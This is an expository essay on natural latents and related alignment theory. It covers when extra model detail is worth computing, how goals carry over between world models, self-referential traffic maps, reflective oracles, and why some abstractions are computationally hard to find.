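Natural latents help little with this choice. The conditions for a natural latent determine what a summary keeps, regardless of who uses it or why. For example, the natural latent over the two depots' sheets is the running station, both for a mildly curious resident and for an engineer about to shut it down, even though only the engineer has a good reason to check more detailed records.

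### When is more detail worth its cost?

Metareasoning, the theory of how an agent should decide what to think about, provides a rule. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald laid its foundations in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). An older theory values information by how much it improves a decision, and *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) explains that metareasoning applies the same idea to information an agent gets by thinking.

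Let U(b) be the expected payoff of the best action given the agent's current beliefs b. If one more computation would change those beliefs to b′, and the agent would then act at once, the value of the computation is

E[U(b′)] − U(b) − cost

The agent keeps computing as long as some computation has a positive value, and then acts.

Suppose consulting the pipe map lowers the payoff by 5 and has a 10% chance of changing where the crew digs, which would raise the payoff by 100. The expected gain is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the net gain is 10 − 5 = 5 and the crew should consult the pipe map. If the chance were below 5%, the crew should follow the street map.

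This 10% is the chance that checking the pipe map changes the decision. The chance that the street map is wrong may be much higher. A street map that misplaces every house by a meter is always wrong, but a driver who checks a better one will take the same route. How much the delay from checking matters also varies. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts a driver avoiding a sudden obstacle, who has to think quickly, with someone choosing how to invest for retirement.

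Although natural latents don't provide the rule, they can sometimes show that more detail isn't worth buying. Suppose a summary of Mill Street leaves only ε bits of the connection between Mill Street and another district unexplained. The details of Mill Street then barely change the crew's predictions about that district. Pinsker's inequality, which converts KL divergence into differences in probability, limits their average value for a decision that depends only on the other district to

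S · √(ε ln 2 / 2)

Here S is the most that the difference in payoff between two options can vary across outcomes. If S is 100 and ε is 0.001 bits, the limit is about 1.9, so the crew should never pay 5 for the details. But this limit doesn't apply to decisions about Mill Street itself, such as where to dig, and those are the most likely to need the pipe map.

The formula above treats each computation as the last, which can make an agent stop too early. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not make her confident enough not to evacuate a city, but two or more could.

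The crew could have the same problem. Suppose a shortcut would save it 100 if two stretches of ground are both free of gas lines, but hitting a line would cost 1,000. Each stretch independently has a 1/2 probability of being clear and costs 5 to check. Finding one stretch clear doesn't make the shortcut worth the risk, so the first check on its own is worth −5. But a crew that checks the second stretch whenever the first is clear spends 7.5 on average and has a 25% chance of saving 100, so it gains 17.5 on average.

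Calculating the benefit of computing exactly would require considering every possible sequence of later computations, which is rarely feasible. Callaway and colleagues observe that this benefit is at least that of one more step and at most that of perfect information. For the shortcut, these limits are 0 and 25. Their program learns from experience how to weight the two limits. They tested it on a task in which an agent can take up to 29 samples, each of which reduces its reward, before guessing a yes-or-no outcome. The program scored at most about 5% below the best possible policy and about 20% above the rule that looks only one step ahead.

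In that test, the agent knew the right probabilities for what each sample would show. A real crew has to estimate its 10%, probably from earlier jobs where it consulted both maps, and a crew that has only used the street map has no such jobs to draw on.

### The cost of deciding

Deciding whether to consult the pipe map also takes time. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian say that fully optimizing the choice of computations for each decision is seldom useful, because doing so is often harder than solving the original problem.

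The crew gains 5 per job on average if it always consults the pipe map. If it could foresee exactly which jobs the map would change and consulted it only on those, it would gain 0.1 × (100 − 5) = 9.5 per job. Deciding case by case can therefore add at most 4.5 per job, and if the deciding itself uses up more than that, the crew would do better to follow a fixed rule.

Russell and Subramanian propose judging the agent's whole program in this way. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its hardware can run would do better in its environment. The crew's program might include a standing rule to read the pipe map before digging deeper than half a meter, even though this wastes time on some jobs. Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines and illustrate the approach with a model of an automated mail-sorting facility. Finding the best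 program for an agent with several models of a city is a much larger problem, and someone has to solve it before the agent can benefit.

Wentworth describes another way to save effort in his review of his own 2020 post, *The Pointers Problem*. Programmers can store an infinite list as a short rule that generates its entries, and compute only the entries they need. An agent can similarly store a rule for generating a large world and work out only the parts that bear on its question. It can treat its goals the same way. If the total payoff is a sum of terms and the agent's choice of action affects only the third, it can compare that term across its options and ignore the rest.

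This lets an agent skip irrelevant details, but the agent still has to decide how many of the relevant ones are worth generating. The approach also works best when one rule generates everything. The crew's maps came from different surveyors, so the pipe map may contradict the street map instead of adding detail to it.

### Harmless errors and contradictions

When two models share variables, an agent can switch between them by copying the shared values across. One reviewer of natural latents gave the example of two simulations of the same molecules. Someone could run the faster one until an important interaction began, then copy the atoms' positions and velocities into the slower one. They would have to use prior probabilities to fill in anything the faster model left out.

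This works well if the models agree about the variables they share. The theorem on translation between Alice and Bob has the same limitation, since it requires them to make identical predictions about the observables in question, though not about anything else. If we treat the crew's two maps as Alice and Bob, a natural latent over the hospital's taps and sprinklers can carry over from one map to the other even if they put the fire hydrants in different places. But the theorem doesn't apply if the maps give different predictions about the taps.

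A small difference between levels is easier to handle. A lemma that Wentworth and Lorell use in their proofs applies here, although they don't use it this way. Suppose the street-level model treats water demand in two districts as independent given the weather, and the KL divergence from the pipe model's predictions about the weather and both demands to the street-level model's is 0.02 bits. The lemma implies that in the pipe model, the two demands share at most 0.02 bits of information given the weather.

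The models would then agree on what links the two districts, but they might still give different figures for how much water people use on a hot day. The lemma doesn't help the crew decide which figure is right, and no published extension of the theorem appears to resolve such disagreements.

De Blanc's procedure for translating goals measures how much two models disagree by the divergence that remains under the best translation between them. For example, an agent that starts at the left end of his corridor should reach the right end after three moves according to the four-place model, but after four according to the five-place model. Translation also loses some information. If we translate one of the two inner places of the four-place model into the five-place model and back, we recover the same place about 85% of the time.

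However, this measure adds up errors without regard to the agent's goals. A more useful test, suggested by metareasoning, is to find the best action under each model and compare the values of those actions in the more detailed model. By this test, a two-meter error in the street map is harmless to a driver but serious for a crew digging near a gas line.

The test assumes the detailed model's payoffs are correct, so the crew also needs evidence about which model is wrong. Suppose the street-level model predicts low pressure at the hospital on 10% of days and the pipe model predicts it on 20%. If the pipe model is right, each day's record favors it by about 0.064 bits on average, and the crew needs roughly 100 days of records to reach odds of 100 to 1 in its favor.

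But given enough records, an accurate detailed model will beat any approximation. The crew already knew the simpler model was approximate, so that alone is a poor reason to discard it. A better reason would be that its errors lead to bad decisions more often than the crew had allowed for. If checking the pipe map turns out to change 30% of digging decisions instead of 10%, the crew should check it more often and probably redraw the street map.

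### What does a goal refer to?

Some disagreements also affect the agent's goal, because the better model may not contain what the agent was trying to achieve. De Blanc represents the goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each state of the old model. If φ translates new states into old ones, the agent can score a new state by applying φ and then U.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how their states are labeled. He also wants models with nearly the same structure to translate into each other almost perfectly. Even with these requirements, the correct translation may be debatable. He thinks the agent in the corridor should still go to the right end, but he allows that it might stand one step short, because the corridor is longer than it had believed.

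Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* is about the same difficulty between two minds, such as a person and an AI system trying to help. People's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world. For example, someone might pay to have her name engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft. She cares whether the name is really there, though she may never find out.

Her goal can't just be her own estimate of whether the name is there, because a helper could then satisfy it by lying to her. It also can't be defined over a complete physical description of the world, since people had values long before they had heard of quantum fields. A helper that relies on her model will repeat her mistakes, but the things she cares about may not be defined in a better model. Wentworth asks what a helper should do if someone wants ghosts to be happy but ghosts don't exist.

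He is more optimistic about trees, because even an alien with a radically different model could notice that examining one tree gives it information about others, and so find the pattern that people call "tree." This is close to the idea of redundancy that he later built into natural latents.

### Goals defined on natural latents

The theorem on translation turns this into an argument that some goals will survive a change of model. Suppose an agent's goal depends only on Λ, a natural latent over two observables. The agent then adopts a new model that makes the same predictions about those observables and has latents that fully explain the connection between them. By the theorem, the new latents determine Λ, so the agent can work out the value of Λ in the new model and apply its old goal to it.

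The hospital's water supply is a good candidate. The crew can tell from either the taps or the sprinklers whether the hospital has water, and the supply explains why they agree. Any new model of the pipes that explains this agreement must then determine whether the hospital has water, whatever the new pipes are made of. De Blanc's procedure searches for a good translation with no guarantee that one exists. The theorem provides that guarantee, but it doesn't find the translation.

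The guarantee is weaker when the conditions hold only approximately, because it limits errors in bits, regardless of how much they matter. Suppose a flood closes the hospital about one day in 1,500. Whether it floods on a given day has an entropy of only about 0.008 bits. A translation with an allowed error of 0.01 bits could therefore lose the difference between flood days and ordinary days, even if preventing floods is the agent's whole purpose.

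Many goals also don't depend on natural latents. If someone removes the plaque at the last minute without leaving a trace, nothing on Earth shows whether the plaque is aboard. The owner still cares whether it is aboard, but only one distant part of the world contains that information.

### Gravity and caloric

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to develop concepts that will carry over to later theories. They claim that a natural latent over two parts of the world should carry over to a new theory if the old theory's predictions about those parts were right and the new theory's latents account for everything that connects them. They mention that general relativity has to reduce to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit, but they don't work through the example.

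The Sun's mass can serve as a test. In Newton's theory it is very nearly proportional to a³/T², where a is a planet's average distance from the Sun and T is the time it takes to go around. In units of Earth's distance and year, Venus has a = 0.723 and T = 0.615, and Jupiter has a = 5.20 and T = 11.86. Both give a³/T² within about 0.1% of 1, the value for Earth, so either orbit is enough to find the Sun's mass. If we ignore the planets' small pulls on each other and treat their distances as unrelated, the mass also explains everything the two orbits have in common, which makes it approximately a natural latent.

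General relativity predicts nearly the same orbits, so it should also determine the Sun's mass, and it does. The mass determines how strongly the Sun curves the space and time around it. But general relativity drops Newton's idea of a force pulling on the planets, which instead follow the straightest available paths through this curved region. The theorem guarantees that the new theory can recover the old variable's value, but the new theory may explain that variable in a completely different way.

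The two theories disagree about Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. How large this disagreement is depends on how precisely we record the observables. If both theories predict a century's shift with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1 arcsecond, the KL divergence between them is about 1,300 bits. If the standard deviation is 1,000 arcseconds, it is about 0.001 bits. An agent that wants its concepts to survive may therefore benefit from defining them over rough measurements.

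In the late eighteenth century, many chemists believed the now-abandoned theory that heat was a weightless fluid, called caloric, that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones and could not be created or destroyed. The theory correctly predicts that equal amounts of water at 20°C and 80°C will mix to about 50°C, but it has trouble explaining the heat produced by friction. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the boring continued, although the metal should have held only a limited amount of caloric.

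Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss caloric, but their conditions give a reasonable result when applied to it. Caloric theory predicts the mixing experiments correctly, so the quantity of heat that passes from one body to another should carry over to the new theory, and physicists now describe it as a transfer of energy. The two theories make different predictions about friction, so the theorem guarantees nothing in that case.

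A goal that refers to caloric is harder to translate. Suppose a machine's purpose is to keep the amount of caloric in a tank constant. In the mixing experiments, caloric behaves like energy. But in 1824 the engineer Sadi Carnot assumed that caloric passes through an ideal heat engine without loss, and the quantity that does so is thermodynamic entropy. The machine could keep either the tank's energy or its entropy constant, and these are different goals. Each translation works for one set of experiments, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

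These examples fit Wentworth and Lorell's claim, but they are a weak test of it, because it is easy to say in hindsight that the concepts that survived came from the parts of the old theory that predicted correctly. A chemist in 1780 could have checked whether a latent was natural in his own model, but he couldn't have known how well that model would predict experiments nobody had tried. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that natural latents give scientists a possible way to check that their work is likely to last, which seems about right.

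### When the goal has no counterpart

The theorem can also produce a translation that nobody wants. Suppose a family believes that a ghost visits their house on some nights, and that on those nights the floors creak and the bedrooms turn cold. The family can infer the ghost's presence from either sign alone, and the ghost explains why the signs occur together, so it is a natural latent. In a better model, a draft causes both signs. By the theorem, the draft determines whether the "ghost" is present. But someone who wanted the ghost to be happy has no reason to care about the draft, because the evidence never supported the belief that the thing in the house had feelings.

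One reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* proposed making the translation part of the agent's hypotheses from the beginning. The agent would have a fixed, loosely specified model in which its goal is defined. Every more detailed hypothesis would have to include a map from its own states to the states of this model. For the crew, the fixed model might represent only whether the hospital has water. Each hypothesis about the pipes would include a rule for which states of the pipes count as the hospital having water.

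An agent like this never faces an ontological crisis, because it can't adopt a model in which its goal is undefined. But it also can't consider that its fixed model might be wrong in a way that no map can repair. For example, if the fixed model contains a happy ghost, every hypothesis must have something that counts as one. The reviewer also left open what we can expect such an agent to learn when two hypotheses make the same predictions but interpret the goal differently.

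Another commenter argued against imposing a general rule for matching old concepts to new ones, because how to reinterpret a goal depends on the agent's own preferences. Someone who learns that there are no ghosts might drop a goal that involved them, or might decide that she had always cared about being kind to the dead and start tending their graves. Comparing her old model with her new one wouldn't show which she would choose.

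## Is the modeling agent part of the modeled world?

So far, the city has stayed the same whichever map the crew reads. But the crew and its maps are parts of the city too. The crew's van takes up space on Mill Street, and a complete map would show the van, along with the crew's plans for moving it. If the crew publishes the map, drivers who read it may change their routes and make it inaccurate.

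The theory of natural latents can treat an agent as part of the world it models, because the theorems apply to any observables, including parts of the agent's own body. If an agent puts a thermometer under each of her arms, her temperature is approximately a natural latent over the two readings, as it would be for any other patient. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, explains that AIXI assumes it acts on its environment from outside, with a policy that no event in the environment can overwrite. The natural latent theorems don't need this assumption, but because of it AIXI couldn't foresee what would happen if it dropped an anvil on the computer running it.

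### Finding oneself on the map

An agent can't store a full copy of itself in its own model. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* suggests using a pointer instead, since a data structure can contain a reference to itself. For example, a digging crew's map might include the line "the van goes to the next dig marked on this map." To find out where the van will be at noon, the crew only has to look up the next dig, which is on Mill Street.

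Other questions can't be answered this way. Suppose the map is meant to recommend the emptiest street, and drivers follow its recommendation. The crew can't tell which street will be emptiest without knowing which one the map recommends, but that recommendation depends on which street will be emptiest.

Wentworth also warned against treating the whole agent as a sealed box with known inputs and outputs, since its parts may have their own goals. An agent that saw itself this way also couldn't learn anything from a scan of its own brain.

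The agent also has to recognize which part of the model represents it, or it can't tell which imagined changes to the model correspond to its own actions. Natural latents don't help with this. "The driver of the van" might be a natural latent over the van's radio log and its fuel receipts, but the driver can't learn from the theorems that the latent refers to her. If the agent and its model are both computer programs, the agent can easily search the model for an exact copy of its own code. But no algorithm can decide in every case whether two differently written programs compute the same function, so the agent might fail to recognize itself in another form.

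### A forecast that drivers read

Suppose two roads lead downtown, and each takes 10 minutes plus 20 minutes times the share of drivers who use it. A published map marks the north road as faster, and everyone believes it and takes that road. The north road then takes 10 + 20 × 1 = 30 minutes and the south road takes 10, so the map is false because people trusted it. If drivers instead follow a map that assigns each of them a road at random, about half use each road, and both take about 10 + 20 × ½ = 20 minutes. This is a Nash equilibrium because no driver can gain by changing only their own choice.

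A map could also publish a forecast p of the share of drivers on the north road. If p is below ½, everyone expects the north road to be faster and takes it, so the true share is 1. If p is above ½, everyone takes the other road and the true share is 0. The forecast can be correct only if p = ½ and the drivers, who then expect both roads to be equally fast, happen to split evenly.

Wentworth described this problem in 2019 using the example of Google's traffic map of New York. He suggested that the map could be most accurate if it randomized among several routes. He also imagined a troll in the department of transportation who regularly checks the map and closes roads to make it as inaccurate as possible.

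The theorem on translation between Alice and Bob assumes a fixed probability distribution P(x₁, x₂) over the observables. For the two roads, the distribution is P(x₁, x₂ | m), where m is what the map publishes. Suppose a camera at each end of the district records whether the north road, the south road or neither is clearly busier. The natural latent over the two cameras then depends on the map:

| What the map publishes each morning | Minutes on the north road | Minutes on the south road | Natural latent over the cameras |
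|---|---|---|---|
| "North is fast" | 30 | 10 | A constant |
| The name of one road, chosen by a single coin toss | 30 or 10 | 10 or 30 | The named road, 1 bit |
| Separate random advice for each driver | About 20 | About 20 | A constant |

The theorem holds within each row. But Alice can't find the natural latent first and then publish a map based on it, because what she publishes determines which row applies. Suppose she studies the city while a radio station tosses a coin every morning to choose which road to name. She will find that the busy road is a natural latent. If she then gives drivers random advice and they follow it instead of the station's, there will no longer be a busy road.

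If Alice knew how drivers would respond to every possible map, she could work out the natural latent for each one, but the theorem still wouldn't determine which map she should publish.

### Ordinary maps first

Wentworth planned to begin with maps that don't refer to themselves. Modeling a traffic map and its readers as opposing players in a game requires specifying the map's objective, and he expected a theory of ordinary maps to supply it. He also expected that theory to describe how physical processes produce accurate maps. A theory of self-referential maps would need that description to identify mapmakers in the world, including the agent itself.

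He divided the work into two levels. The first was a theory of abstraction between causal models that could also handle a map containing a copy of itself. The second would cover what happens when an agent changes how it makes maps. He called second-level problems "hard mode" because an agent's goals may be defined in terms of the old map, and the agent cannot check the new one from an outside view.

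Wentworth took several steps toward the first level in 2019 and 2020. *Cartographic Processes* defines a process that includes the streets, the paper map, and all the people, equipment and calculations that connect them. He noted that accurate maps don't form spontaneously, so this process is always causal. He ultimately wanted to map such processes.

*Abstraction 2020* includes a post on what goes wrong when a causal model contains maps. Usually a coarse causal diagram has roughly the same shape as the detailed one. For example, molecules in a fluid affect only their neighbors, and so do the larger parcels of fluid in an engineer's equations. An embedded map can make the two diagrams look completely different. Suppose a traffic map uses no data from the roads but predicts traffic very accurately from the weather and the school calendar. It seems to respond to the roads until a truck overturns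 and the map doesn't change. A coarse model with an arrow from the roads to the map can still be correct, but only if "block the road" in the coarse model means both blocking the road and altering the map in the detailed one.

Part of a model can react to a counterfactual query on that model. Suppose ten accurate gauges measure the pressure in the same main, and an alarm sounds if any gauge disagrees with the rest, so it normally stays silent. If the crew uses its model to work out what would happen if one gauge read zero, the modeled alarm sounds because that gauge no longer matches the others. *Examples of Causal Abstraction* describes such a component as one that could detect when it is in a counterfactual query.

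In *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models* (2020), Wentworth asked how an agent could arise from parts that aren't agents. He drew an agent as a loop, because its choice depends on a model that includes the choice. Adding ordinary arrows to a causal diagram never creates such a loop, but he suggested that a diagram without loops might have a coarse description that contains one. The alarm is a partial example. It behaves as if it could see whether someone had altered the diagram, but it has no loop back into its own model. Wentworth wanted a theory of which ordinary systems have agents as their coarse descriptions, but the post doesn't provide one.

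### A world without loops

Wentworth's underlying view is that the world contains no self-reference. It is one large causal diagram in which every event depends only on earlier ones. Self-reference appears when a modeler discards information to make the diagram small enough to use. For example, Monday's traffic affects Tuesday's map, which affects Tuesday's traffic. If the modeler leaves out the days, this chain becomes a loop in which the map depends on the traffic and the traffic depends on the map.

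This removes the paradox but doesn't make the map accurate. If each day's map names the road that was faster the day before, everyone switches roads every morning and the map is always wrong. The map does better if it adjusts gradually. Suppose it starts by sending everyone north, then each day lowers that share by one percentage point for every minute the north road was slower. The first gap is 20 minutes, so the share falls to 80%, then to 68%, and after ten days it is within half a point of 50%. If the map lowers the share by five points per minute instead, traffic swings from one road to the other forever.

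The equilibrium is the same in both cases, but to predict whether the city will reach it, a modeler needs the details of how the map learns. This supports Demski's argument, in his exchange with Wentworth, that a theory has to explain how a reasoner finds an equilibrium.

### Two copies of one agent

Wentworth also tried to derive a theory of decisions from abstraction. Suppose two navigation apps, each used by half of the drivers, run the same program on the same data. If the program always recommends a single road, both apps recommend the same one and every driver takes 30 minutes. A modeler who treats the first app as a separate agent and holds the second app's answer fixed at "north" would expect the first to recommend the south road and every driver to take 20 minutes, but the two apps can't give different answers.

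According to functional decision theory, an agent in this situation should act as if it were choosing for both copies. *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Calling a program an agent means summarizing it as something that maximizes a certain objective and discarding the details of its code. In Wentworth's theory, such a summary is valid only if the details it discards are independent of the details of other things. The two apps share their code, so the summary is invalid for either app alone, but it can be valid for the pair.

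This would turn a dispute about the best choice into a question about whether an abstraction is valid. It would also explain why an agent might randomize, since the details of one copy can be independent of those of the other if each makes its own random choices.

Wentworth admitted that the argument had "huge glaring holes." The drivers' travel times depend only on which roads the apps name, so it isn't clear why an app's decision should depend on whether its internal details match another app's. His best answer was that an agent doesn't know in advance what its own program will output, so the shared code is evidence about what both copies will do. He wasn't satisfied, because this relied on uncertainty about the results of a computation, a topic he had hoped to leave until later. He also couldn't explain how to treat two apps that behave identically but share no code.

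### What kind of thing is a belief?

Demski doubted that a theory of ordinary maps would extend to self-referential ones. In the comments on *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, he argued that self-reference may change what kind of thing a belief is. If a crew gives a 50% chance that a buried valve is open, the valve is already open or shut, and they could dig to find out. But if a traffic map gives a 50% chance that a driver will go north because any other number would make itself false, there is no existing fact to discover. Demski thought these two probabilities might be fundamentally different. He added that self-reference might also change what an abstraction is.

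Demski also pointed out that a map's predictions can make themselves true. Suppose the city plows only the road that the map predicts drivers will use. Whether the map predicts the north road or the south road, the forecast would come true, even if one road is twice as long. A standard that rewards only accuracy would score both forecasts equally. It could even favor a map that warns of danger on both roads, since empty roads are easy to forecast. He therefore expected that the standard for a good ordinary map would need to change. He thought studying ordinary maps alone might lead to the right theory, but that keeping self-reference in mind would rule out many tempting simplifications.

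Wentworth agreed that this was the right problem to worry about, but was more confident that the answer would look like probability. He hoped for an interpretation that would cover both uncertainty and the randomness in games. He also gave an example in which discarding information requires randomness even without self-reference. In it, someone rolls two dice, sees the result, and wants to forget everything about the sum while remembering as much as possible about the rest.

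A commenter found a way to preserve everything about a roll of two dice except the information in its sum. For each possible sum from 2 to 12, the person rolling draws a random pair of dice values with that sum, then replaces the pair that has the real sum with the real roll. Someone who rolled a 3 and a 5 might remember a list such as (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (1, 4), (3, 3), (6, 1), (3, 5), (5, 4), (5, 5), (5, 6), (6, 6). The list doesn't reveal which entry is real, so it contains no information about the sum, but it preserves about 1.9 of the roll's 5.2 bits.

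Without randomness, she couldn't remember anything about the roll. Only one roll has a sum of 2, so a fixed rule would always produce the same memory for that sum. To avoid revealing the sum, the rule would have to produce that memory for every other roll too.

The example shows that randomness has a separate use in a theory of discarding information. It doesn't answer Demski's objection, because the dice have already landed and no belief about them can change the result.

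Demski mentioned two theories that handle self-reference well though neither started with it. Logical induction acquired good self-referential properties once its other requirements were met. The philosopher Hartry Field worked on the logic of vague terms and ended up with a theory of statements about their own truth. These are encouraging precedents for Wentworth's plan, but developing them meant giving up standard Bayesian reasoning in the first case and classical logic in the second, which is the kind of change Demski expected self-reference to require.

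The main results on natural latents since then do not address who was right. Wentworth and Lorell define mediation and redundancy over given observables, and the approximation bounds and condensation theorems also start from a given distribution. None of these results includes a rule for choosing what to publish when the distribution depends on what is published.

### Agents that predict themselves

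Other researchers have put agents into their own models directly. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted a foundation for game theory that treats players as ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds. They imagined programs that can consult an oracle, which gives answers no ordinary program could calculate. The oracle can say whether the probability that a program will produce a given output is above some threshold, even if that program consults the same oracle. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

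Suppose the troll asks the oracle whether the north road is more than 50% likely to close, then keeps it open if the answer is yes and closes it if the answer is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the road closes half the time. The probability of closure is then exactly 50%, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. This works only if the troll learns about the forecast through the oracle. If the troll could read a published forecast of exactly 50%, it could make the forecast false by always closing the road in response.

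Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents who use a reflective oracle to reason about one another will play a Nash equilibrium, with the randomness coming from the oracle's answers. Demski and Garrabrant note that this lets an agent reason about other agents in the same way as any other part of the environment. Reflective oracles are uncomputable, but Jan Leike and colleagues later showed that a program can approximate the answers of some of them by repeatedly revising its guesses, though it can't in general tell when those guesses have become final. Wentworth had ruled out oracles in 2019 because he wanted a theory that a computer could implement.

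AIXI can also be changed to predict its own actions along with its observations, a variant Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI. The agent is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes it correctly. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* reports that useful guarantees about how well joint AIXI predicts its own actions are hard to find, and therefore considers the worst case, in which an adversary picks those actions.

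Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, combined self-prediction with an oracle. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes," each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. If w(λ) is the prior weight of universe λ, the agent gives a history h of actions and observations the probability

ρ(h) = Σ w(λ) λ(h)

The agent can use ρ to predict its own next action and what it would observe after each possible action. It learns about the world from its own choices as well as from what it sees.

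For an agent's predictions to become accurate, one of its hypotheses must describe the true universe, which contains the agent. This is difficult when two agents model each other. If Alice adds Bob's strategy to her hypotheses, her own best strategy may change. Bob then has to add her new strategy, which may change his, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this regress with an oracle that answers questions about ρ, which already covers programs that consult the same oracle. They prove that a consistent set of answers exists.

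Their agents can also cooperate where standard game theory recommends against it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent playing against an exact copy of itself treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate, so it cooperates. Wentworth's argument for treating two copies as one agent also supports cooperation, but he had no comparable theorems.

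This solution requires uncomputable agents, and exact Bayesian updating would usually be intractable even without the oracle. All of the agents must consult the same oracle, so Meulemans and colleagues concede that the agents' agreement is in a sense computed in advance. The theory also does not explain how an agent could safely rewrite its own goals or decision procedure.

Self-prediction can also make bad habits harder to break. An agent might see departing from its usual behavior as a sign that it lives in a terrible universe. A driver who believes this about taking the south road will always go north and never find out that she is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy in any deterministic environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best response.

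These agents appear in their own models, but they reason about entire universes and don't need small summaries. The theory of natural latents provides such summaries but leaves out the agent. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a neural network trained on records of interacting agents could play a role similar to ρ, because it makes predictions without simulating agents who are simulating each other. For example, a traffic map trained on data from mornings when drivers had used it might predict that the roads it names will fill up. But such a network would probably not include the true universe among its hypotheses, and how accurate its predictions would be without that guarantee is an open question.

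## Can a bounded agent find the abstractions that exist?

A small summary helps a small agent only if the agent can find it. A natural latent may exist over the two depots' sheets, and a reader may be able to work out the latent's value from a sheet. But a crew with a few weeks of sheets and one laptop might never think of a pumping station. Wentworth and Lorell state their theorems in terms of entropy, which measures the uncertainty left for an observer with unlimited time to think. The theorems don't limit how hard a natural latent can be to find.

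An agent cannot recover some latents, however much computing power it has. Psychologists use factor models to explain many test scores by a few hidden traits. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) treats these models as a minimal kind of generative neural network and finds that the hidden factors remain indeterminate even when their number is known. Suppose four gauges measure the pressure in a main, each with an independent error whose variance is four times that of the pressure. Together they account for half of the pressure's variance. Two versions of the pressure can then fit the model equally well and yet be uncorrelated with each other, by a formula Louis Guttman published in 1955.

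The pressure is an exact mediator over these gauges, but no calculation can recover it from their readings. A deterministic natural latent avoids this problem because each observable must nearly determine its value, though the agent must still be able to calculate that value.

### One number, scrambled twice

Cryptographers rely on one-way functions, which are quick to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. A one-way permutation also never gives two inputs the same output, so the output determines the input even though nobody can feasibly compute the input from it.

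Suppose the city picks a secret number s from 0 to 10 every morning. The first depot writes down the remainder of 2ˢ after division by 23, and the second does the same with 3ˢ. If s = 7, then 2⁷ = 128 leaves 13 and 3⁷ = 2,187 leaves 2. Different secrets always leave different remainders, so each sheet fixes s:

H(s | X₁) = H(s | X₂) = 0

The secret s determines everything on both sheets, so the sheets are independent given s. The secret is therefore an exact natural latent.

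With numbers this small, anyone can list all eleven cases. Cryptographers use primes of more than 600 digits and suitably chosen bases, so the secret holds about 2,000 bits. They assume that no feasible test can distinguish two sheets made from one secret from two sheets made from unrelated secrets. This is called the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. Nobody has proved it, and a large quantum computer would break it. But if it holds for the computers an agent has, the two sheets look like unrelated random strings to the agent, while an unlimited observer sees the 2,000 bits they share. One-way scrambling alone wouldn't ensure this, because a one-way function can reveal half of its input.

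The agent can easily store the latent. The first sheet and s determine each other, so a copy of the first sheet is an exact natural latent. But the agent can't calculate that copy from the second sheet, and has no evidence that it should try. With the right key, converting one sheet's number into the other's is easy. Since 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3, someone who knows the key, 8, can raise the first sheet's 13 to the eighth power and get the second sheet's 2 without learning s.

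The theorem on translation still holds here. If Bob copies the first sheet and Alice uses s, his latent determines hers, although he can't carry out the translation. In practice, he probably also won't meet the theorem's assumption that the two agents make the same predictions. Even if Bob knows the whole recipe and can generate typical pairs of sheets, he can't calculate the probability of a pair he is given, because he can't tell possible pairs from impossible ones. If he treats the sheets as unrelated, his predictions are about 2,000 bits worse than those of someone with the key.

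### How many places are there to look?

The depots' sheets were already divided into two observables, but an agent with a general stream of records has to choose which to compare and how to group them.

| Number of records | Pairs of single records | Ways to compare one group with another | Ways to sort all the records into groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 28,501 | 115,975 |
| 20 | 190 | 1.7 billion | 5.2 × 10¹³ |
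| 100 | 4,950 | 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ | 4.8 × 10¹¹⁵ |

These counts assume the agent keeps the records it was given. Ten yes-or-no records have 1,024 possible joint states, which can be relabeled as ten other yes-or-no records in more than 10²⁶⁰⁰ ways.

Checking one comparison can also take a lot of computation. If the agent has a table of joint probabilities, it can quickly test for an exact natural latent by following links from cell to cell. But the table has about a million cells for two groups of ten yes-or-no records, and about 10³⁰ for two groups of fifty.

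An agent doesn't have to try everything, though, when small parts of a pattern already show some of it. Suppose twenty noisy readings of the valve are hidden among 1,000 otherwise unrelated records. Any two of the readings share 0.32 bits of information, so the agent can find them by checking all 499,500 pairs, which is a manageable search.

An alarm that depends on many valves at once gives no such clues. Suppose the city has 1,000 independent valves, each open half the time, and the alarm sounds when an odd number of the valves in some unknown set of ten are open. The alarm and the full list of valve states have an exact natural latent, which is whether that number is odd. But a set of valves carries no information about the alarm unless it includes all ten.

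### What is known to be hard?

Several problems close to finding a natural latent are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving any one of them would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One is finding the exact mediator with the fewest possible values. This amounts to splitting a table of probabilities into a small number of simpler tables with no negative entries, which Stephen Vavasis proved NP-hard in 2009.

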